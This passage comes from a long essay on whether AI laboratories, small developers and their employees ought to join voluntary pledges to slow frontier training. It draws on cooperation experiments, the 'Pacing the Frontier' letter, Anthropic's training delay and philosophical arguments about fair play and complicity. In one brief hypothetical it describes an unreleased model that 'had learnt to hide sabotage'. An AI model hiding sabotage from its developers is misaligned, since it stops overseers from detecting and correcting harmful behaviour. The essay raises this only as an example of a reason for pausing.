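If the small developer signs a pledge whose limit it can't reach before the pledge ends, it falls in the first row of the table. It could send a better signal by accepting a limit that would stop some of its planned runs, or by paying for voluntary audits. Frontier laboratories might still ignore the developer, because its intentions hardly affect their plans, but legislators might take notice. They have heard that safety rules would crush small companies, and a small company that accepted audits at its own expense would be evidence against that.

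An employee can sign a statement, refuse certain work or resign. Suppose 20 per cent of a laboratory's staff are worried enough to give up pay for a slowdown. If 90 per cent of these worried employees sign a letter and 30 per cent of the others do, there is a 43 per cent chance that a given signatory is one of the worried employees. If 20 per cent of the worried employees would refuse to work on a run and only 1 per cent of the others would, there is an 83 per cent chance that someone who refuses is one of the worried employees. But a refusal can be strong evidence of worry and still reach few people, because only a manager and a few colleagues may know about it.

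Resigning with a public warning is a visible sacrifice, though other people may dispute its meaning. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that when Anderson Cooper later asked Amodei in an interview whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed Amodei's account almost immediately. People who resign in protest should say in writing exactly what they object to before their employer describes it for them.

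Outsiders may be wrong to read silence as confidence. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves, The Hill reported.

### Experiments on following others

Many people will contribute to a common good if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured this in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put into a common project paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so the giver lost 0.6 and the group gained 0.6. Each student chose a contribution and filled in a table stating what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. A random draw determined whose table counted,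 so everyone had a reason to fill it in honestly.

Half the students gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. About another 14 per cent gave more as the others' contributions rose to around half their tokens, and gave less as those contributions rose further.

Even the conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the others' average. Such small shortfalls can destroy cooperation over time. If every laboratory showed 90 per cent of the restraint it saw from the others in the previous round, restraint would fall by more than half in seven rounds. A pledge to match other members' restraint is therefore less stable than a pledge to restrain by a fixed amount.

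The experiment doesn't explain why anyone should go first. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998), the economist Benjamin Hermalin considered a leader who knows better than the followers whether a project deserves effort. The leader wants them to work hard either way, so the followers have reason to distrust encouragement. But if the leader works hard too, they can infer that the project is worth it.

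Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested this idea in *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (2007). In simplified units, each of two players could keep something worth 1 or contribute it. A contribution was worth 0, 0.75 or 1.5 to each player, with equal probability. In one version, only the first player knew the value, and the second could see the first player's choice.

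If the first player contributes whenever the value isn't zero, the second can infer that a contribution is worth 1.125 on average. That is more than the 1 from keeping it, so the second should contribute too. If the value is 0.75, both then end up with 1.5 instead of 1. But if both players know that the value is 0.75, the second does better by keeping the 1, so the first loses by contributing.

The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Leading by example raised contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the value, and had no effect on either when both players knew it. But Werner Güth, Vittoria Levati, Matthias Sutter and Eline van der Heijden (2007) found that a visible first contribution increased giving even when everyone knew the returns, especially if the leader could exclude others from the group.

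This suggests that a laboratory's pause will influence rivals most when it reveals something they didn't know. If the leading developer stopped because its unreleased model had learnt to hide sabotage, rivals would have good reason to check their own models. They would learn less from a pause prompted by a widely reported accident.

We can't infer from students playing for small sums what share of companies would follow an example. There is better evidence that conditional cooperation matters when livelihoods are at stake. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) ran similar experiments with members of 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because their members spent more time on patrols.

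A laboratory still differs from a villager or a student. Its chief executive may want to reciprocate, but the board can refuse, and investors can move their money to a rival that never stops. The laboratory also has far more at stake, and its decisions pass through lawyers who ask what it will gain. Free riders are also more dangerous when there are only a few laboratories. If each of four rivals had a 30 per cent chance of being an unconditional free rider, as in the students' experiment, there would be only a 24 per cent chance that none of them was. The finding that many decision-makers care what others do is the most likely to carry over to laboratories, but the proportions probably won't.

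### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Altman said the company might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of competing laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and nobody gave up a training run by signing.

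*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list from the first day with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison later reported 1,324 signatories. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff totals, in which 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind had signed by that evening. Many of the others may not have seen the letter yet, so the count can't show that they disagreed with it. Mowshowitz also observed that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on senior people.

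John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it helped to establish common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before the letter, a Google researcher who wanted a slowdown might have suspected that many people at OpenAI did too, without knowing whether they suspected the same of people at Google. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in both China and the United States saw that others also wanted to slow down. The letter could do little to show what people in China wanted, because the four employers with the most signatories were all American.

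The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* rightly concludes from signatories' comments that signing didn't mean agreement, so the number of signatures overstates how much they agreed on. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive. His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his own endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with such powerful technology. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. By contrast, David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

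Mowshowitz thinks this breadth was partly deliberate. The drafters separated preparing to intervene from intervening now, wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause, and didn't spell out the full threat. This gained them signatories but made each signature less informative. A rival could reasonably conclude that more than a thousand employees wanted the option to slow down, but not that any particular number would support using it, let alone refuse work.

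OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. CNA reported that OpenAI said AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, while Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for tools to do this. These endorsements made signing safer for the remaining staff, so later signatures were weaker evidence of courage. They also gave each company public evidence of the other's position, which hundreds of private conversations might not have done.

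The letter may have helped bring about the rapid endorsements of a slower pace that Berkowitz described in September, since executives already knew that senior researchers at rival companies wanted the option. But the summer's break-ins had alarmed all of them, so it is hard to say how much the letter added. Mowshowitz had noticed that Musk's company was conspicuously missing from the list, yet Musk was the first rival to endorse Amodei's essay, so a company's absence from a letter that is easy to sign can be poor evidence of what it will do.

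### How people read Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to start pretraining its next model in January instead of November gave observers more to judge than a signature would have. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley treated the delay as a serious sacrifice and pointed out that Anthropic had made others, such as moving researchers to safety work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that advance the frontier. Reassigning such people is probably a better signal than changing a date, because rivals would gladly employ them and the staff would know if the transfers were a sham.

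Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk and then to the public as safety leadership. The disclosure to investors is better evidence of a real sacrifice, because a company about to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate how far it may fall behind. The publicity is harder to interpret, because the larger sacrifice seems to have received less of it. By the blog's account, Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and Amodei mentioned the sacrifice in a defensive post months later, whereas the six-week delay came with a legislative programme and a round of headlines.

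How much observers should update depends on what they think a less serious company would have done. Suppose a serious laboratory would announce such a delay 60 per cent of the time and others 30 per cent. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic was serious should now raise that to 67 per cent. A sceptic who started at 10 per cent, and who thinks half of all insincere laboratories would do the same for publicity, should move only to 12 per cent. Evidence of what Anthropic gave up, such as the job logs for the weeks in question, would resolve this better than more argument about its character.

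Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei hoped that Anthropic's voluntary steps would be "useful to others". Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI published its own essay the same day and that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down brings a competitive disadvantage, though acknowledging this is not the same as matching Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei, contrasts him with Google, where Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

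The result from Potters and his colleagues gives one reason to doubt that the example will spread quickly. By Amodei's account, no incident prompted the delay, so rivals have little reason to think the company discovered a danger they had missed.

Rival boards may also have noticed that investors did not panic. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, whatever the cause. The delay is a less impressive sacrifice as a result, but rivals may find it a more useful example because they are more likely to copy something they can afford.

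Critics who see only publicity point to the timing. Tech Trenches finds that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or a financing event, but concedes that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. The pattern is weak evidence because Anthropic had so many such events. Every day from 22 September to the end of November fell within 24 days of a major model release or the share listing. Hot Air alleges that Amodei wants regulation run by institutions close to Anthropic and its founders. Even if true, this would explain the request for a law better than the delay, since Anthropic could have asked for the law and still trained on schedule.

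The delay could have been real while also requiring fairly little sacrifice and bringing good publicity. That would fit the mixed record in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with some bold acts that required substantial sacrifice and finds others deeply disappointing. A rival considering a joint pledge should trust Anthropic somewhat more because of the delay, and more still if the company postpones the run again when its security work is unfinished.

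### Practices that spread through recruits

Amodei thinks one company can change the others through what he calls a "Race to the Top". The company shows that responsible practices are possible, then uses competition for staff, customers and good publicity to make rivals adopt them. He doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is his request that new recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He thinks people underestimate this effect because it happens out of sight, through many separate decisions. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company, which accelerates the whole field by being ahead.

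The account is plausible, but it rests mainly on his own experience, and he has reason to remember the successes. He was more cautious in an earlier talk, where, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that other companies had often followed Anthropic's lead but "not always", and that Anthropic sometimes followed theirs.

Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice without caring much about it, and that the rival company they reject may then overestimate its importance to recruits. Suppose the practice decided the matter for 10 candidates out of 100, but 50 of the 100 mentioned it. The rival would overestimate its value fivefold. The error might do some good, but a rival that discovered it would pay less attention to candidates' stated reasons next time. A candidate who turned down a higher salary would give better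 evidence than one who only named a reason.

Forgoing large training runs is also harder to spread this way than most safety practices. A company might publish a risk report to win back five researchers, but it probably wouldn't delay a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars for them. Some engineers would prefer to work for the company that trains the largest models, so a delay could attract safety researchers but drive away the people who carry out the training runs.

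Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published his remarks, that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that this had "real commercial consequences." Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei says the decision set Anthropic's culture, so it may have influenced later recruits even though it didn't restrain OpenAI.

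### How a signal can backfire

A company can use a public pledge as cover for doing nothing more. After endorsing the July letter, a laboratory could answer every question about its pace by pointing to the endorsement, while indefinitely postponing what it endorsed for "some point in the future". Voluntary restraint can also weaken the case for a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that firms may cut pollution voluntarily to head off stricter regulation. Amodei has tried to avoid suggesting that voluntary restraint is enough, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Other participants could do the same by stating, when they join, what the pledge does not cover.

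The leader is especially open to suspicion of self-interest, because a slower race may preserve its lead. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that people accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected to the November proposals on similar grounds. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks laws covering only frontier laboratories would favour those companies, because they can pay for enough legal help to shape the laws and keep newcomers out. Proving sincerity wouldn't satisfy every critic. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

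This suspicion can do more damage than the participant expects, because people who decide that a company's warnings are advertising may also lower their estimate of the danger. One of the anonymous Anthropic employees who signed the letter wrote that many people outside the laboratories still think the capabilities might be marketing. A leading company can reduce the problem by accepting terms that set it back more than its rivals, such as offering to stop for two weeks longer than they do.

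Participants can lose standing inside the industry as well. Craig Parks and Asako Stone found in *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members from the Group* (2010) that people often wanted to remove a member who gave a lot and took little. Some thought the generous member made everyone else look bad, and others thought this person was breaking the group's norms. An employee who refuses to work on a run may offend colleagues who stay on it, and lose access to the meetings where the next run is planned. Signing anonymously avoids most of this risk, but then observers can't tell whether a signatory is a senior researcher or a new hire.

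A public pause that nobody follows can discourage the next attempt. Suppose observers think there is a 40 per cent chance that the other laboratories are willing to pause together. The chance that at least one will follow a six-week trial pause is 60 per cent if they are willing and 5 per cent if they aren't. When nobody follows, observers should lower their estimate of willingness to about 22 per cent. If the trial is so short that the chance of a follower is only 20 per cent even when the laboratories are willing, the estimate should fall only to about 36 per cent. A laboratory that starts a very short pause should therefore say in advance that it doesn't expect an immediate response.

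People may also learn the wrong lesson from a failure. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first riots, even though the crowd is almost identical. The same could happen with 100 researchers deciding whether to refuse work on a run. Their managers would see a single refusal and conclude that hardly anyone else cared, when one more early refusal would have brought in all the rest. An employee in that position has reason to look for a second person before going public.

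## Judging a participant who declines

Someone who criticises a laboratory for staying out of a pledge may mean that it made a mistake, that it acted wrongly, that it is to blame, or that it owes people an explanation. A laboratory can deserve any one of these verdicts without the others.

### Four verdicts

A refusal is a mistake if the participant's own aims and evidence favoured joining. For example, the small developer would make a mistake, without wronging anyone, if it turned down a pledge that would never have restricted it and lost a government contract as a result.

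Someone who acts wrongly fails in a duty to others, but isn't always to blame. Suppose the leading developer declines the pledge because its head of testing faked a safety report, and its next model does great damage. Training that model was wrong, but the directors couldn't have known, so the head of testing is to blame.

People can also deserve blame for a refusal that does no harm. An executive who believes a pledge would save thousands of lives, but stays out to protect a bonus, deserves blame even if the pledge had so many loopholes that joining would have achieved nothing.

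Whether a participant owes an explanation depends largely on what it has said before. A laboratory that has spent years warning the public about fast progress owes one to the people who believed it, even if it has an excellent reason for declining.

A participant's defence for declining has to answer the specific charge against it. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifying an act, or arguing that it was right or at least permissible, from excusing it, or admitting it was bad but denying full responsibility. "We did more good by spending the money on security" is a justification and "our auditors misled us" is an excuse, though people usually call both excuses.

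### Fair play

The small developer's main defence is that the frontier would advance at the same speed whether or not the developer joined. The principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart stated in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), doesn't depend on whether joining makes a difference. Hart argued that people who restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit.

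John Rawls developed the idea of a duty of fair play in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). He considered a just scheme that benefits everyone but needs nearly everyone's cooperation, so that one person could take the benefit without doing the work. He argued that anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do their part, even if it would survive without them.

Suppose every frontier laboratory stops large training runs for a year. The small developer benefits from the same reduction in risk as everybody else and may also gain some of the laboratories' customers. On Hart's principle, the laboratories can complain if the developer refuses to share the burden. If only two laboratories stopped and the frontier kept advancing, they would have no such complaint, because there would be no benefit to share.

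Robert Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and post a list assigning each adult a day to run it. You have sometimes opened your window to enjoy the music. Nozick thought you still don't have to give up your assigned day, because people can't put you under an obligation by giving you something you never asked for. The small developer could make the same argument about a pledge that a few large laboratories wrote without consulting it.

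In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons distinguished accepting a benefit, which can create an obligation, from merely receiving it. In his example, Jones refuses to help dig a neighbourhood well, then sneaks out at night to draw water from it. Jones has accepted the benefit and owes his share. Simmons thought people accept unavoidable benefits, such as cleaner air, only if they know that others' cooperation provides them and think the benefits are worth the burden of contributing.

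By this test, a developer that sincerely thinks AI poses little danger hasn't accepted the safety that others' restraint provides. But if it rents the chips that members have released and advertises to the customers they can't serve, it is accepting a different benefit, and taking advantage of their restraint as deliberately as Jones takes the water.

George Klosko replied to Nozick that some goods are so important that we can presume everyone wants them. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), he argued that people must contribute to such goods, such as national defence, even if they never accepted them, provided that the benefits are worth the burdens and the scheme shares both fairly. Music in the street isn't important enough to qualify, but protection from an AI catastrophe would be, if the pledge provided it. It is harder to show that a pledge protects people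 than that an army does, because people who agree that survival matters can still disagree about whether a pause makes it more likely.

In *Moral Free Riding* (1995), Garrett Cullity argued that free riding is unfair because free riders give themselves a privilege they couldn't justify giving to everyone, and that they can do this even if they never accepted the benefit. He agreed that some unrequested benefits create no debt. In one of his examples, a man leaves his shoes outside overnight and finds that elves have repaired them beautifully and left a bill. The man may refuse to pay, because everybody would be worse off if anyone could do unrequested work and charge for it.

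Cullity's account suggests asking a developer what it would like everyone to do. If it hopes all the others will abstain while it trains, it is claiming a privilege. If it would prefer that everyone trained, its refusal may be unwise, but it isn't making an exception of itself.

The principle also limits what members may ask. A fair share for the small developer might be the same fraction of its training budget that the large laboratories give up, or a contribution to the auditors' costs. The developer could fairly refuse to pay a $500 million deposit. If the drafters ignored its reasonable objections, they have little basis for calling it unfair when it declines to join.

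### Complicity

A developer that declines and keeps training also takes part in a collective activity, and Christopher Kutz argued that people can be responsible for what they do together even if their own part makes no difference. The main example in *Complicity* (2000) is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. Kutz counts about 8,000 airmen. Each contributed very little, and the firestorm was already burning before many of them dropped their bombs. If responsibility required making a difference, hardly any of the airmen would be responsible. Kutz thinks each is accountable because he intentionally took part in destroying the city.

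The argument applies more directly to an employee than to a small company. Two thousand researchers at one laboratory knowingly work together to produce a model. If training that model is wrong, a researcher who writes code for the run shares in the wrong, even if the run would have finished only an hour later without them. Rival developers don't share a project, and each would be glad if the others failed. A small developer therefore isn't complicit in the leader's run merely because it declined to sign the pledge, though it could become complicit by supplying chips or training data for that run.

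Jobs further from the training run are harder to judge. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team at Google DeepMind was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. O'Callahan wasn't training a model, but he knew what the chips were for. A cook in the same building also helps the researchers work, but isn't trying to make AI faster. A safety researcher falls somewhere between them, because the company may need the safety work to release its next model, but the researcher hopes to make that model less dangerous.

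A charge of complicity can't establish that frontier training is wrong. If the training is permissible, the cook, the chip designer and the researcher are not complicit in any wrong.

### Whether building it is wrong whatever others do

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander rejects the view that worried companies have a duty to stop alone "regardless of whether they expect race dynamics to continue", and that their worried employees should quit even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.

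Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, presumes the opposite. He writes that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing is to stop, and you need "a damn good reason" to continue. He calls racing to superintelligence "rather deontologically evil". Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they have better results than the alternatives.

He qualifies this by saying that he isn't a deontologist, and that someone might decide to build it anyway after weighing costs and benefits. He objects to pretending that there is nothing to weigh against building it. So both writers allow a careful company to keep training in some circumstances, but they disagree about how much it must show first.

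A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer, though neither writer uses it. Suppose that exactly one company will build the first superintelligence. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the careful company builds it, R the chance if a careless rival does, and w the weight the careful company gives to a catastrophe it causes compared with one it fails to prevent. It may continue only if:

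w × r < R

Suppose r is 10 per cent and R is 12 per cent. A company that cares only about the outcome has a w of 1 and continues. A company with a w of 2 must stop unless the rival's risk is above 20 per cent. Alexander's argument holds with only a small difference in safety between the companies if w is near 1, but requires a large one if w is high.

Whatever the weight, the company has to estimate r for itself and R for its rival, and it is likely to err in its own favor on both. Vitalik bases a similar moral objection on Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", stronger in the hands of good people than bad ones, whereas violence works equally well for both. Vitalik thinks Plan C, in which careful companies race ahead to gain time for safety work, fails that test. It also fails the older test of acting as you would want everyone to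 act, since any company can believe it is the careful one and race for that reason.

Alexander could reply that he recommends racing only to companies that are in fact more careful. Everyone could follow that rule without disaster if everyone judged correctly. The reply would be more convincing if outsiders did the judging. A laboratory that declines a pledge because it considers itself safer than its rivals should therefore let outside evaluators compare them, and should join if the evaluators find no difference.

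By thezvi's account, Alexander also compares developing frontier models to using them. Customers help pay for the next training run, so if any contribution is forbidden, a subscription might be too. thezvi finds the comparison appalling and sees it as another version of the argument that an evil act is fine if someone else would do it. Kutz's distinction applies here, because an engineer sets out to produce the next model and a subscriber who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't, even though part of the fee pays for it. The subscriber may have some reason to cancel, but a much weaker one than the engineer has to stop.

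### "Someone else will do it"

The best-known test of this excuse comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the work will continue even if he refuses, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

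If only results count, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams doubted this, arguing that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do if we don't stop them. A theory that requires George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever somebody worse is available counts those convictions as one more preference to add up, and so ignores what Williams called his integrity.

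George is in the same position as an employee deciding whether to refuse to work on a large training run. Turning down the weapons job corresponds to abstaining from the run, and taking it corresponds to declining the pledge.

The colleague's argument also has a practical weakness. George can slow the research only by doing the job less well than the other chemist would. Holding back secretly would deceive his employer, but working as hard as his employer expects would produce the weapons he opposes. An employee at an AI company who says "someone keener would replace me" has the same problem, unless they use the position for something the replacement wouldn't do, such as reporting a failed safety test or arguing openly for a delay. It is reasonable to ask them for an example of what they would do differently.

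The claim that someone else would do the work may also be wrong. Brookings quotes an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has grown but very few people can push the frontier further. If one of them refuses, the job won't simply go to the next applicant. The claim is probably true for most of a laboratory's thousands of employees.

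Even then, the kind of work matters. A hired killer can't excuse a murder by proving that another killer was waiting outside, because the duty not to murder isn't a duty to keep the number of murders down. But a lorry driver who delivers fuel to an airport may reasonably say that the flights would leave anyway. The excuse is strongest when the work is permissible in itself and the complaint is only about its consequences. An employee who thinks the work is probably safe but would prefer the industry to slow down can therefore largely rely on it, though not one who agrees with thezvi that the work is gravely wrong.

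### Testing the excuses

A participant may decline because they don't believe the warnings about AI risk. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent or higher. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* gives the median as 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how the survey worded the question, and rightly adds that the researchers may be mistaken.

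Ordinary scepticism about extinction risk isn't enough to justify declining. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, and thinks a successful pause would remove a tenth of that risk, should still expect the pause to save about eight million lives. The doubt has to be much stronger than that, or be about whether a pause would help at all. A company also can't treat not knowing whether its model is safe as a reason to doubt the danger. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether its model Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

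Some people doubt only that the danger is near. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, accepts that the risk is real but sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) A developer that agrees with him has a fair reason to decline a six-week pause in 2027. But that reason holds only until late 2029, so the developer should say what it will do then. Its doubt is sincere if it tells investors, regulators and recruits the same thing and can name evidence that would change its mind. Laboratories that have published warnings about catastrophe can't use such doubt as an excuse to decline.

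Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks people worry far too much about getting AI rules exactly right. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that a badly designed rule will very often just slow things down by accident. If she is right, someone who wants a slower pace should put up with a clumsily drafted pledge.

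A voluntary pledge can fail in ways that speed up AI development or hide what members are doing. A ban on pretraining might free chips for reinforcement learning, and a limit that binds only the most careful laboratory might let the least careful one take the lead. Faults like these justify declining, but an awkward reporting form or a tokenizer problem that members could fix in a month does not. A developer can show that its real objection is to the drafting by publishing the changes it wants and signing if they are made.

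If hardly anyone has joined, there is no working scheme to take part in, and the chance that one more member would decide the outcome may be close to zero. This is enough to answer a complaint about fair play, but not the objection that the run is wrong whatever others do.

The excuse "we would stop if everyone did" is easy to check, because the developer can promise to stop once the others have. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, describes a July march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's, where protesters demanded that the chief executive of every major laboratory make that promise publicly. A chief executive who gives this excuse but won't make the promise must have another reason. The reason might be good, for example that nobody has agreed what counts as a rival "credibly" stopping, but then the company should propose a test.

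**Ruinous loss.** Morality rarely requires people to ruin themselves for a small chance of helping, so a large enough loss can be reason enough to decline. This excuse is more convincing from a person than from a company. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. George's situation is similar, and few people would blame him harshly for taking the job.

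A company should first show that it has looked for a less damaging way to abstain. Irving proposes that a laboratory move its capabilities staff to alignment and product work, then resume capabilities work if nobody follows. This option makes it much harder to claim that any pause would be fatal. A company that would only lose some market share doesn't face ruin. A small company that would miss its next loan payment has a better case for declining, and could ask the larger members to compensate it before it does.

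**A better way of helping.** A company may decline because it believes it can do more good another way. Anthropic argues that it can raise standards across the industry as a leading company, and Decker argues that leaders need a lead to take burdensome precautions. If leaders paused, he writes, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Such claims can be true without justifying a decision to decline, because a company can often abstain and still do the other work. Anthropic, for example, delayed a run and kept its safety teams. The excuse is sufficient only if joining would prevent the other work and that work would plausibly do more good than abstaining.

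We can judge whether a company's reason for declining is sincere by what it does instead. A laboratory that saves $500 million by declining and adds $20 million to its safety budget has replaced the pledge with a much smaller contribution. One that prefers a law to a pledge should support a law that could stop a run. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, reports that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Secretary would have to bring a detailed case to a single court in Washington to halt training. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it, so a six-month stop would take at least four successful cases. If Wiblin's description is accurate, the bill would be a poor substitute for a pledge, though a slow legal way to stop a run may still be better than none.

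Executives have duties to staff and investors, so they can't be as generous with other people's money and jobs as with their own. But courts give directors a lot of freedom. In 1968 a shareholder sued the owners of the Chicago Cubs for refusing to install lights for night games, which other teams played profitably. An Illinois court declined to interfere, partly because the directors might reasonably have been thinking of the effect on the neighbourhood. Anthropic has even more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance investors' returns against other people's interests and a stated public purpose.

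Duties to investors also don't entitle a company to put strangers in serious danger. A factory owner can't justify poisoning a river by pointing to the shareholders. The excuse is sufficient when the danger is modest and abstaining would break a specific promise, such as a contract to deliver a model to a hospital. It is sincere if the executives asked their investors and staff what they want, since some may want the company to stop. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, has pledged to donate his equity, so not all shareholders put the share price first.

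### The three participants, with few members and with many

| Participant | Few others have joined | Nearly all the others have joined |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | May decline a long stop, but owes an explanation and must still be able to defend its own next run | Acts wrongly, unless joining would make catastrophe more likely |
| Small developer | No fault | Owes a proportionate share; at fault if it exploits the others' restraint |
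| Employee of a frontier laboratory | No duty to resign because of the pledge; may have a duty to refuse work they believe is gravely wrong | Needs a strong reason to stay on the run, especially if it depends on the few who stay |

If no rival has joined, the leading developer can reasonably turn down a six-month pause that would cost it the lead after three months. Refusing a six-week trial is harder to defend, because the developer would still be ahead when the trial ended. Once nearly everyone else has stopped, a leader that keeps training does more than free ride. The fastest developer sets the date of the next advance, so the leader's run would cancel the delay the others stopped to create, and it would also win their customers. An executive who understands this and still declines in order to widen the company's lead deserves blame. An executive with good evidence that a secret project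 elsewhere would overtake everyone may not be doing anything wrong.

The small developer faces no such charge, because it can't undo the delay. But when everyone near the frontier has stopped, it may be tempted to borrow heavily and catch up. A company that was a year behind at the start of an 18-month pause could be setting the frontier after a year, and would then have to meet the same standard as the leader.

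An employee who doesn't sign the pledge when only 20 of 2,000 colleagues have signed does not obviously wrong those 20. But the employee can't be certain that signing would have no effect. Noahpinion lists several researchers who left laboratories over safety before Coxon, including Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, and has no explanation for why Coxon's resignation was the one that put AI extinction on national news. Nobody has a duty to risk a career on an effect that unpredictable.

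If 1,900 of the 2,000 have refused, the remaining 100 are no longer easy to replace. The run may depend on each of them, and management will probably offer them a great deal of money to stay. An employee who shares the others' fears about the model but stays for the bonus has no good answer to colleagues who complain, unlike one who stays to shut the systems down safely.

### Declining openly, joining for show and breaking the promise

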